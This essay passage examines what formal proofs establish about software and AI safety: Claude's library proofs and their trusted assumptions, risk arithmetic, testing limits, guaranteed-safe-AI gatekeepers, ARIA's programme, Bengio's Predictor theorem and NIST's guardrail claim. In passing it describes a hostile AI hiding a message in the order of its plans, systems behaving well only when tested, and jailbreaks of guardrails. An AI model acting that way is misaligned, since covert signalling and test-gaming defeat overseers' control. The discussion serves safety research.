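Several things remain:

- the formal model of a RISC-V processor
- the model of how Linux treats a running program, including a fixed memory budget
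- Rocq's kernel
- the specifications derived from the fuzz tests
- the physical processor

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, acknowledges that working on compiled code shrinks this trusted base but still considers it "huge". All the proofs share the same two models, so a reviewer has to check those only once. But an error in a shared model could undermine all 239 proofs, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

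The theorem also covers only crashes. A function that decodes a picture incorrectly still passes unless the fuzz test contains an assertion that would catch the error. The team proved more about one program. According to OpenNET, Claude showed that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, follows its published standard.

The largest gap is between the modelled computer and the ones people own. The model has a single thread, so it leaves out bugs that appear only when parts of a program run at the same time. It also assumes static linking, which copies all the library code into one file. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically, so the system loads shared library code when the program starts. Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge this.

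Someone with an ordinary laptop therefore has to trust the compiler again. Their laptop runs different instructions compiled from the same source code, and the RISC-V proof is good evidence about those instructions but not a guarantee. The instructions can differ greatly even for simple tasks. Leip compares two versions of the standard function for comparing text. The simple version, compiled for RISC-V, has 14 instructions and 4 branches, while the optimised version that a common x86 library selected has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

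Other projects are closing parts of this gap:

- Leip's team at the security company Zellic proved a security property for complete runs of an x86 program. The proof assumes one specific processor and no outside interference with the program, among other conditions. It also allows the program to crash while starting up, before its main part begins.
- Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the messaging app Signal's protocol code, unmodified and compiled for the ARM processors that most phones use. About 6.5 million lines of proof rest on 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model. That is roughly 500 printed pages, which a team could review but which could easily contain a mistake.
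- Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, work on proofs about an operating system kernel that take account of interrupts, memory translation and power failures. Their kernel, xv6, is a small one for teaching, but the same approach could eventually replace assumptions about an operating system with theorems.

### From 239 entry points to "verified libraries"

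The DevOps.com headline, "Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries" (Smith, 2026), suggests that the proofs cover the libraries as a whole. The summary below it is more accurate and mentions "security properties". OpenNET begins with proofs that 123 libraries have no memory errors, and mentions threads, dynamic linking and hardware faults only near the end. EconoTimes put the 239 entry points in its headline and wrote that the guarantee "does not establish that the libraries have no other bugs".

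Each of these libraries can offer hundreds of functions, and the proofs don't protect a program that calls a function no fuzz test reaches. Keles recommends always naming the properties proved and never calling software simply "formally verified". A headline following this advice might be "Claude proves that 239 test programs for 123 libraries can't crash on a modelled computer".

### Three checks from outside

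A reader can first check that the developers have released the specification, the proof and the exact version of the program that the proof covers, and then compare that version with the one in use. Anthropic's release includes the proofs for targets that needed no changes, the specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, and trusted components. Anyone who depends on a library that Claude repaired should check whether the release also includes its proof. Rocq and Lean each have a command that lists every unproved statement a theorem depends on. A long or unfamiliar list is a reason for suspicion, because a single false assumption can make anything provable.

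The second check is to run the proof through an independent checker. Anthropic did this with its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using a second implementation of the kernel. An invalid proof would then pass only if both kernels had a bug that let it through. A second kernel does not help if both check the wrong statement, which the Ethereum Foundation points out could happen because of a bug in the part of Lean that translates human-readable statements for the kernel. According to Keles, a tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate new Lean proofs. For a neural network, the nearest equivalent is a verifier that outputs evidence and a checker that somebody else wrote.

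The third is to try to falsify the guarantee on the real program, under its stated conditions. For the delivery robot, this means attacking the classifier on the robot's own processor, using images altered within the certified radius and sent through the real camera software. For a training program, it means an audit like the one by Tramèr and colleagues.

A tester can also compare a formal model with the thing it is supposed to describe. As part of the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal account of how the standard interpreter behaves. OpenNET reports that the two interpreters then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs and agreed on 99.95 per cent of them. They differed on roughly 850, all of them known edge cases.

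## How far a proof should raise confidence

A proof can contain a mistake, and a valid proof can describe a machine that differs from the real one. Anyone deciding whether to use a system therefore has to turn the theorem into a realistic estimate of risk. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) proposes a way to do this for global catastrophes, and the method works equally well for smaller risks, such as those from delivery robots.

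### The chance that the argument is wrong

An argument for safety is sound if the proof is valid and all its assumptions hold. Let $f$ be the chance that the argument is unsound, $r_1$ the risk of harm if it is sound, and $r_2$ the risk if it is not. The total risk is

$$r_1\,(1-f) + r_2\,f$$

A theorem supplies only $r_1$.

Suppose a theorem puts the risk of a collision at one in a billion per run. There is a 1 per cent chance that an assumption fails, and the risk is then one in a thousand. The total is

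$$10^{-9} \times 0.99 + 10^{-3} \times 0.01 \approx 10^{-5}$$

or about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the stated figure. A stronger theorem would not help. If it put the risk at one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in 100,000. Halving the chance that the assumption fails would halve the total.

Correcting for the chance that a guarantee fails matters only when the stated risk is very low. If a predictor is guaranteed an error rate of at most 10 per cent, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the guarantee fails, the expected error rate is at most 10.9 per cent.

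When the stated risk is one in a billion, doubt about the argument behind it will usually raise the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take stated risks at face value, the estimate in the example falls only to about one in a million, still a thousand times the stated figure.

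### Where the 1 per cent comes from

A 1 per cent chance that an argument fails can apply to individual runs or to the whole design, like the two probabilities in a nested statistical guarantee. If joggers exceed the speed assumed in the theorem in 1 per cent of runs, the makers can count those runs. A mistake in the proof would affect every run, and the makers have to judge how likely a mistake is.

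One guide is how often similar reasoning has gone wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true share with serious flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though lives depend on it. Of the 50 theorems from a top mathematics journal mentioned earlier, seven lacked a necessary assumption, though most of these omissions were trivial. None of these figures comes from safety proofs, so they give only a rough idea. For software, Rushby's *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009) lists the ways formal verification can go wrong and suggests how much weight an assessor should give each one.

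Long arguments offer more opportunities for mistakes. Before the RHIC particle collider opened in the United States, physicists calculated the chance that it would create a form of matter that could consume the Earth. The calculation took about 30 steps and gave a chance of less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent.

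Two researchers noticed a gap in the safety argument after the collider had been running for five years. The argument treated the survival of the Earth as evidence of safety, but only people on a surviving planet can do such calculations. Its conclusion was apparently still true, since the corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion, even lower than the physicists had thought.

The risk if the argument is unsound, $r_2$, is hard to estimate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that someone who learns that a proof is wrong still doesn't know whether the system fails often or rarely. They suggest, as a cautious option, treating any failed assumption as a system failure. In the example, this raises the total risk from one in 100,000 to one in 100. The estimate of one in a thousand for $r_2$ therefore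 needs as much support as the 1 per cent chance that the argument is unsound.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends such numbers against the possible objection that they are guesses. Using the example of the *Challenger* space shuttle, it argues that when people have to make a choice, they have no alternative to rough estimates by experts. Such estimates are good enough to show that one in a billion is not credible, but too rough to distinguish one in 50,000 from one in 200,000.

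### Whether a second argument helps

Suppose the makers find a second argument for safety that also has a 1 per cent chance of being unsound. If the two arguments are independent, the chance that both are unsound is one in 10,000, and the total risk falls from one in 100,000 to about one in ten million.

Arguments are rarely that independent. If both rely on the same camera model, and that model has a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that both fail is at least 0.5 per cent, so the second argument removes at most half of the risk. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in software. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping the versions will fail on different inputs. In experiments, this improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because inputs that are hard for one team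 tend to be hard for the others.

The safety report for the Large Hadron Collider, a later and more powerful machine, used arguments that rely on different facts, with each later argument covering cases in which the previous one fails. The first was that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they could be a danger only in the collider if they shed their electric charge, and known physics suggests that they couldn't. Even if they could, the long lives of certain dense stars show that black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth.

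A backup argument can be useful even if its claim is much weaker. Strigini (2025) notes that regulators like to see evidence that a risk is at most one in 10,000 alongside a claim that it is at most one in ten million, although the weaker claim would be unnecessary if the stronger one were certain. Suppose the stronger claim has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and the weaker one is certain. The total risk is then at most about 1.1 in a million. Without the weaker claim, it could be as high as 1 per cent.

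*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) studied an argument about cyber misuse. According to the paper, high confidence will probably be very hard to reach for individual claims about future outcomes, and harder still for a whole argument. It suggests that several diverse arguments for the same claim might help.

### Why testing cannot confirm very small failure rates

If a system fails each independent trial with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. This drops below 5 per cent when $p$ is larger than about $3/n$. So after $n$ trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

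| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at 1,000 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 8,200 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$. A change to the software may also introduce new faults, so strictly speaking, the engineers have to start counting again.

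*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) does similar calculations for aircraft. If a flight control system may fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights, its average time to failure has to be about ten billion hours. Engineers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000.

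Engineers can also extrapolate from the bugs they have already fixed. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target after 23 repairs. But the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Testing is more practical for systems that make few decisions, unlike a robot that makes five a second. A system that makes one decision a month, and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per decision, would need only 16 days of testing.

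Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which describes how evidence should change an observer's beliefs. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000. An observer who expects a million hours without failure after a 1,000-hour test must have expected close to that before the test.

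They acknowledge that extreme targets can be reasonable, because even one failure per billion hours means about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But they argue that nobody can show by testing that complex software meets such a target. British guidelines for nuclear plants at the time therefore told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

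### How a proof can reduce the testing needed

A proof can support some of the prior belief that testing can't justify. Rushby builds on Littlewood's idea that a program may be perfect, meaning it never fails. In this approach, assessors estimate the probability that the program is imperfect, and a proof lowers that probability.

Suppose the makers of a delivery robot are 99 per cent confident that their proof applies and that the robot therefore practically never collides. If the proof does not apply, the robot has some unknown collision rate $q$. They then do $n$ test runs without a collision. If $q$ is high, the robot would probably have collided in testing, and if $q$ is low, it does little harm. The worst case lies in between, at $q = 1/n$, and the average risk on the next run is at most

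$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \frac{0.37}{n} \approx \frac{0.0037}{n}$$

where 0.37 is approximately the chance of surviving $n$ runs with a collision rate of $1/n$.

After 3,000 clean runs, the risk is at most about one in 800,000. By the rule of three, testing alone would need about 2.4 million clean runs to give a bound that low. That rule gives a 95 per cent confidence bound, though, which is not quite the same as an average risk. If the makers are only 90 per cent confident in the proof, the limit after 3,000 runs is about one in 73,000. The tests also have to resemble actual use for these limits to hold.

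A proof of one part of a system can help too. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) considers systems in which either of two components can prevent an accident. One is complex and supported only by test results, while the other is so simple and thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect. For a delivery robot, these might be a learned policy that brakes for people and an emergency stop that cuts the power when a laser detects anything within a metre.

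If the policy fails in one dangerous situation in 1,000, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the emergency stop is imperfect, the chance that both fail is at most one in 100,000. Components often fail on the same inputs, but the two figures can still be multiplied because whether the emergency stop is perfect depends on its whole design, not on which situation the robot is in. The makers therefore need 3,000 tests of the policy without a failure, instead of 300,000 of the whole robot. However, "perfect" means that the emergency stop works in every situation, so a stop that relies on a laser that can't detect glass would not qualify.

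Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* that an assessor's doubts about the two components may be related. Suppose the makers are equally likely to be careful or careless. If they are careful, the two probabilities are 0.02 and 0.2 per cent; if careless, 0.18 and 1.8 per cent. The averages are still 0.1 and 1 per cent, but the average of the products is about 1.6 in 100,000, which is 64 per cent higher than the product of the averages.

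### Whether proofs of programs can earn trust

Computer scientists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether proofs should raise confidence in real programs at all. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians have read, restated and used its proof, and not because anybody has derived it by formal rules.
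2. Nobody will read the long and tedious proof that a real program is correct.
3. Such proofs therefore can't earn trust, and people have to believe them blindly or not at all.

Good historical evidence supports the first premise. A false proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, went unrefuted for eleven years. American and Japanese mathematicians once published contradictory results, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's proof. In 2019, the safety expert Peter Ladkin reread the paper and found its account of mathematical proofs accurate (Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*).

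The second premise is also true, but the conclusion does not follow, because people can trust a proof they haven't read if they trust the program that checked it. Many people can examine a small proof checker and use it on thousands of proofs, which is the kind of social process that De Millo and colleagues described. They thought fully automatic verification was out of the question, and predicted that for a real program the verifier's message "will never read 'VERIFIED.'" Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reports that a colleague of an editor reprinting the paper accused it of "polemical overreach", an accusation that is fair on this point.

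Two of their other arguments have held up better. People's requirements are informal and a specification is formal, so the step from one to the other has to be informal. Also, a specification is a useful check only if it is independent of the program, but engineers often adjust each to fit the other. Something similar happened with FrodoKEM, where the program contained an error but passed its proofs because the specification contained the same error.

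### Whether anyone can prove a physical system correct

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different argument in 1988 (*Program verification* was the paper's title). Three of his critics summarised it in a letter, and he largely accepted their summary:

1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee how a program will perform.
2. Mathematics can guarantee this for an algorithm, which is abstract, but not for a program that runs on a machine, because people can learn how physical things behave only from experience.
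3. Attempts to guarantee the performance of programs therefore have little to offer and could do great harm.

*Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) rejected the first premise as a "straw man" and called Fetzer's paper "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer replied that the computer scientist Tony Hoare actually held the position he was attacking. Hoare had written that people can in principle work out all the consequences of running a program "in any given environment" from its text by pure deduction. The logician Jon Barwise observed in a 1990 follow-up to *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) that whether this supports Fetzer depends on whether "environment" means a physical computer or a mathematical model of one.

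The second premise is essentially correct. Ladkin's counterexample is that every program, on any machine, provably meets a specification that is always true. This refutes the claim that such proofs are literally impossible, but a specification that rules nothing out is useless. *Meanings as programs* (2025) treats a program as a mathematical object, which makes the premise false by definition but does not make a physical robot more predictable.

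Fetzer's argument fails at its conclusion. Barwise points out that all applied mathematics has the same limitation. Astronomers can't prove where a satellite will be next week, but they can predict it very accurately because they have good evidence that their equations fit. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), Paulson, who builds proof assistants, likewise appeals to the success of mathematics in describing the physical world. A proof can also provide evidence that tests can't. In *Fetzer* (2019), Thomas gives the example of a proof that no combination of inputs makes a number overflow the space reserved for it.

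How much the second premise matters depends on what the model has to describe. Fetzer's critics argued that a real logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical description that the difference hardly matters, which is reasonable for a processor. But Barwise distinguishes the correctness of a program from that of a whole computer system, which includes its surroundings and users. He writes that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" next to modelling users. A safety theorem about a delivery robot needs a model of pedestrians, so Fetzer's point applies much more strongly there.

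In his reply to Ardis and colleagues, Fetzer defended the narrower conclusion that nobody should pursue verification in the false belief that it can guarantee a program's performance, and few of his critics would disagree.

### What machine-checked proofs and AI provers change

Ord and colleagues divide the errors that can make an argument fail into errors of theory, model and calculation. A proof checker nearly eliminates errors of calculation within the proof. Suppose the 1 per cent doubt about the robot consists of a 0.5 per cent chance of an invalid proof and a 0.5 per cent chance of a wrong model. Machine checking removes almost all of the chance of an invalid proof, so the total risk falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 200,000. After that, only better evidence about the model can reduce the risk much further.

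AI provers mainly change how much work a proof takes. De Millo and colleagues objected that engineers constantly modify real programs, and that changing a single line might invalidate a proof. That objection is much weaker if an AI prover can write a new proof after each change. People still have to review the specification and the model of the machine, and both may change too.

Proving a specification is also weak evidence that it is the right one. Suppose 5 per cent of AI-written specifications are trivially true, like the earlier statement about $3^x = 5$. If a prover succeeds on all of these but on only half of the others, nearly 10 per cent of the specifications it proves are trivial. Even a prover that succeeds on every specification would only bring the share back to 5 per cent.

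Proofs that are easy to produce could even make a system more dangerous, if engineers respond by removing other protections. De Millo and colleagues called this the "Titanic effect". Their example was a programming language whose designers made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified. Suppose the makers of the delivery robot remove its emergency stop because the theorem makes it seem unnecessary, and a failed assumption now causes a collision one time in 10 instead of one time in 1,000. The total risk of a collision then rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, even though the theorem is still true.

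## Proposals for AI systems with guaranteed safety

The most ambitious plans would use proofs to control very capable AI systems, including ones more intelligent than people. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argued that only mathematical proof would be enough. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, grouped this plan with several others under the name "guaranteed safe AI".

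Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case for proofs with the limits of testing. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A more capable system might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only then. They want developers of such systems to have to demonstrate safety, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do.

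### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal adds three components to the AI system:

1. A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
2. A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable, in the terms of the world model.
3. A **verifier** produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model.

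Suppose an AI system balances supply and demand on an electricity grid. The world model covers demand, weather and equipment failures, and the specification limits the probability of a blackout. Every hour, the AI proposes a plan and a proof that the plan keeps the probability within this limit. A small program called a gatekeeper checks the proof and carries out the plan only if the proof is valid. Like a shield in reinforcement learning, the gatekeeper works with any AI, even an untrustworthy one.

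A hostile AI could still choose among the acceptable plans, for example to hide a message to another system in the order of the switching operations. Some advocates would therefore also require a proof that no other plan meets the specification. The AI could then decide only whether to answer, which conveys one bit of information.

### What a successful proof would establish

For the grid, the guarantee would be roughly this:

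Suppose the world model includes every effect of the AI's plans that matters to the specification, and never underestimates the danger. Suppose also that the verifier is correct and that the AI can affect the grid only through the gatekeeper. Then the probability that a plan causes a blackout within the next hour is at most the stated limit.

The proof is an abstract guarantee about the modelled grid, as Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly acknowledge. One of the three criteria in their definition of a guaranteed safe AI system is that the world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification. No verifier can check this criterion, because its proof starts from the model. Somebody has to establish it with measurements and engineering judgement before the system meets the definition.

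The definition is also looser than the word "guaranteed" suggests, because it allows not only proofs and probability bounds but also estimates that approach a valid bound as computing power grows. Like guarantees that hold only with infinite data, such estimates may guarantee little in practice, where computing power is limited.

### Whether anyone can build the world model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, likes formal verification but thinks some of its advocates promise too much. He made this argument in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. One of his objections is that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The gatekeeper design avoids this problem because the proof is about the plan, not the network that produced it.

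His objection to world models is harder to avoid: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather they spent that time working out directly what could go wrong. Another critic, Andrew Dickson, argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of formal rules. Exact predictions would also need starting data that nobody can collect, such as the state of every molecule in a patient's body.

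Defenders reply that a model can leave out most of the detail if its errors only overstate the danger. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this, where feasible, as part of their definition. Mitsch and colleagues' theorem about ground robots already works this way. It assumes nothing about pedestrians except a top speed, $V$, so nobody has to collect data on their intentions.

This approach can make a system useless. To cover the fastest human sprinters, $V$ would have to be about 12.5 m/s. The delivery robot in the earlier example would then need a gap of 14.2 metres instead of 3.1 before it could accelerate, and on a busy street it would hardly ever move. The assumption would still be false for a cyclist going fast downhill.

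Erring on the safe side is even harder when nobody knows which facts matter. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested using proofs to control machines that synthesise DNA. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that each sequence is safe for humans, which he said would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Defenders say the plan was only for experts to approve a list of sequences and for the proof to show that the machine can make nothing else. That is much more achievable, but the proof would not show that the listed sequences are safe.

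Some defenders also think biological proofs are possible in principle. To show that a virus can't infect people, they would check each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any combination could let it in. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies, which they consider acceptable for the sake of caution. They acknowledge that the scheme is beyond current capabilities. Even if it worked, it would not detect a virus that destroys crops.

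Defenders cite Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned to play in a simulation, as evidence that simplified physics can be good enough. Its designers represented the soft rubber of the bat with a few extra springs, and the robot beat many human players. But nobody has proved a bound on the simulation's error, and losing points because of a modelling error is acceptable in table tennis.

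A monitor can compare the model's predictions with events and hand control to a simpler backup system when they diverge. The proof then only has to show that the backup could still take over after the next step or two, which is easier than proving a plan safe for a month. The guarantee depends on the model, and a monitor can reveal that the model is wrong, which answers critics who have asked why a system with a guarantee would need one. The monitor helps only if a mistake in the model shows up before an accident, for example if the grid's frequency drifts for a while before anything fails.

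Human behaviour is the hardest thing to model. It is unclear what a safely pessimistic model of human psychology would contain, or how a specification could forbid an AI from manipulating people. Defenders largely concede this, and do not expect to guarantee the safety of systems whose effects depend on what particular individuals do. Nor do they expect to guarantee the safety of chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. They would start with narrow systems that scientists understand well, such as those for power grids and supply chains, and then build many more narrow systems.

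This makes the proposal more credible but much narrower in scope. Advocates say guarantees are urgent because general AI systems may soon be too dangerous to use without them, but guarantees look feasible only for systems that aren't general. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a narrow tool is easy to turn into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and having a program carry out the answers. A gatekeeper can't prevent this unless every such program has to go through it.

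Other researchers still want guarantees for agents built on language models, but of a weaker kind. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use "guarantee" for a bound on a probability under stated assumptions. Their example is a care-home robot whose plans must pass three checks:

- The plan fits the instructions and the home's rules.
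- The robot's surroundings are of a kind for which somebody has certified it.
- Its movements stay within safe limits.

If each of the three checks succeeds 99 per cent of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, all three succeed about 97 per cent of the time. The guarantees about movement apply only in the certified surroundings. Bensalem and colleagues list translating informal instructions and policies into formal ones as an open problem.

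### How ARIA's programme changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a programme on these ideas since mid-2024, with £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

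The plan included £18 million to develop machine-learning systems that could write the necessary models and proofs. ARIA cancelled this part in 2025, while choosing whom to fund. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway. The selection would more likely than not have ended without a winner.

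Ammann, the programme's present director, set out its second thesis in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It reports that the £18 million went to mathematical tools for AI systems to use. It also says the plan changed partly because international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, which is a second reason for the change. The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient.

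ARIA is funding open-source software that lets large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, and lets people review them. The first application is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that control power grids, water systems and air traffic. HACMS, an American military research programme, had already shown that verified components could withstand sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with a crew. ARIA may later apply the software to energy, transport and medical devices, but its programme ends in 2027.

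Neither of ARIA's reasons concerns whether gatekeepers work, so the change is not evidence for or against them. But the programme's goal is now more modest. A verified firewall could protect a power station from attacks by people or AI systems, but it would not limit what an AI system does elsewhere.

The firewall's proof would also be only as good as its specification. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mainly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to review carefully. AI systems will help write those too, sometimes unfaithfully. The thesis lists as an open question whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

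### A theorem about an honest predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training an AI that has no goals rather than restraining one that might have bad ones. This AI, the "Predictor", answers questions with probabilities. Its training data present most text as a person's claim, so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training rewards it for matching the probabilities that follow from the data by Bayes' rule, and never for what happens after somebody uses its answers.

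A guardrail uses the same Predictor to estimate how much each answer would raise the odds of some specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer. The paper calls a Predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail would still raise the odds of harm by more than a chosen limit. The theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

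$$\Pr[\text{dangerous}] \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues define the two numbers by sorting all possible Predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the target. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make the share of dangerous Predictors within a band.

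If, in every band, one random Predictor in a million is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, then at most one trained Predictor in 1,000 is dangerous. The proof takes only a few lines. The dangerous share after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$ in every band, so the same limit holds over all bands. The paper calls the theorem "algebraic" once the reader grants the requirement on $C_{\text{bad}}$.

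Formally, that requirement is only that $C_{\text{bad}}$ be finite. With finitely many bands, some finite value always works, given the paper's assumption that training can't reach Predictors that were impossible at the start. But that value may be so large that the bound exceeds 100 per cent. The conclusion therefore depends on both numbers being small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

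The paper argues that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 people, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 of the chatbot's messages to each person. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 mistakes is $10^{-20{,}000}$. The paper notes that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

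Without independence, the share of dangerous Predictors could be much larger. Suppose one Predictor in 100 has learned to treat flattery as always harmless. That one error might make it misjudge all 10,000 messages, and about one Predictor in 100 would then be dangerous.

The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm, so it should not favour dangerous Predictors. This is plausible, and such training has an advantage over methods that reward an AI for its effects on the world. But this is an informal argument for the theorem's main assumption, not part of the proof. Testers could show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is large by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but finding none would not show that it is small.

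The safety argument also requires the ideal Predictor, which matches the target exactly, to be safe with the guardrail. Checking each answer separately does not ensure this. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that raises the log-odds of harm (the natural logarithm of the odds) by less than 0.01. If the effects add up, 1,000 such answers could raise the log-odds by almost 10, enough to turn a risk of one in a million into one of about 2 per cent. Perfect training would then produce a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues write that developers must check or assume that this does not happen.

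The theorem measures risk by the probabilities that the data support, and the data may not reveal every hazard. So a Predictor still counts as safe if it causes harm in a way nobody could have inferred from the data. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, malicious prompts, or agents that use the Predictor. The paper also specifies what labelling the training text must achieve, but does not give a finished method for doing it.

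Roughly, the theorem is that if dangerous Predictors are rare to begin with, and training doesn't make them much more common, then training will rarely produce one. The abstract states both assumptions, which is more than many papers do. The theorem gives researchers two definite quantities to study, but it doesn't yet give them a number for the risk.

### NIST's proof that guardrails can't suffice

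A claim that safety is impossible also depends on its assumptions. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that, for any finite set of guardrails, some adversarial prompt will get an AI system to disregard its rules. Vassilev (2025) set out the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, and Vassilev (2026) published it in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy*.

The proof assumes that prompts can have any length and that a policy forbids infinitely many of them. This is reasonable, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden request by adding harmless text. The proof represents the guardrails as a checker, which accepts a statement only if the statement is true and has a proof that the checker can verify. The theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement it can't verify.

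The statement used in the proof is "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$", where $x$ is an unacceptable prompt and $n$ is a large number. A prompt that repeats one letter a million times has a short program, while a long random string does not. The argument adapts a 1974 proof by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. Suppose the checker could verify a statement of this kind for any $n$, however large.
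2. Write a program that goes through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts such a statement about some prompt $x$. The program then outputs $x$.
3. Only the number $n$ in this program varies, and writing it down takes few digits. For large $n$, the program is therefore shorter than $n$.
4. A program shorter than $n$ has now output $x$, so the statement that the checker accepted is false. This is a contradiction.

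Chaitin's mathematics is sound, but the statement the checker can't verify is about how far a prompt can be compressed. A guardrail has to determine whether a prompt is harmful, and the proof doesn't show that this is ever impossible. Step 2 even assumes that a program can pick out the unacceptable prompts. The argument would also work if the program searched all strings instead, but it would still be about compression.

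NIST's conclusion does not follow. Suppose, for example, that a chatbot answers 100 approved, harmless questions and blocks everything else. The theorem applies because the chatbot blocks infinitely many prompts, so there are facts about their compressibility that no checker can verify. But if the software works, no harmful prompt gets through.

Vassilev's second theorem applies to real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. In one of the two cases in its proof, the chosen statement is false for every unacceptable prompt, so failing to verify it is not a limitation of the checker.

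The other case works only if the search program is shorter than $n$, and $n$ can't be much larger than the length of the longest prompt. A prompt of a million tokens, at Vassilev's four characters per token, is about 32 million bits long. The search program has to contain the checker. If the checker is a neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters, it takes up 16 billion bits, so the contradiction does not arise unless somebody can compress the network enormously.

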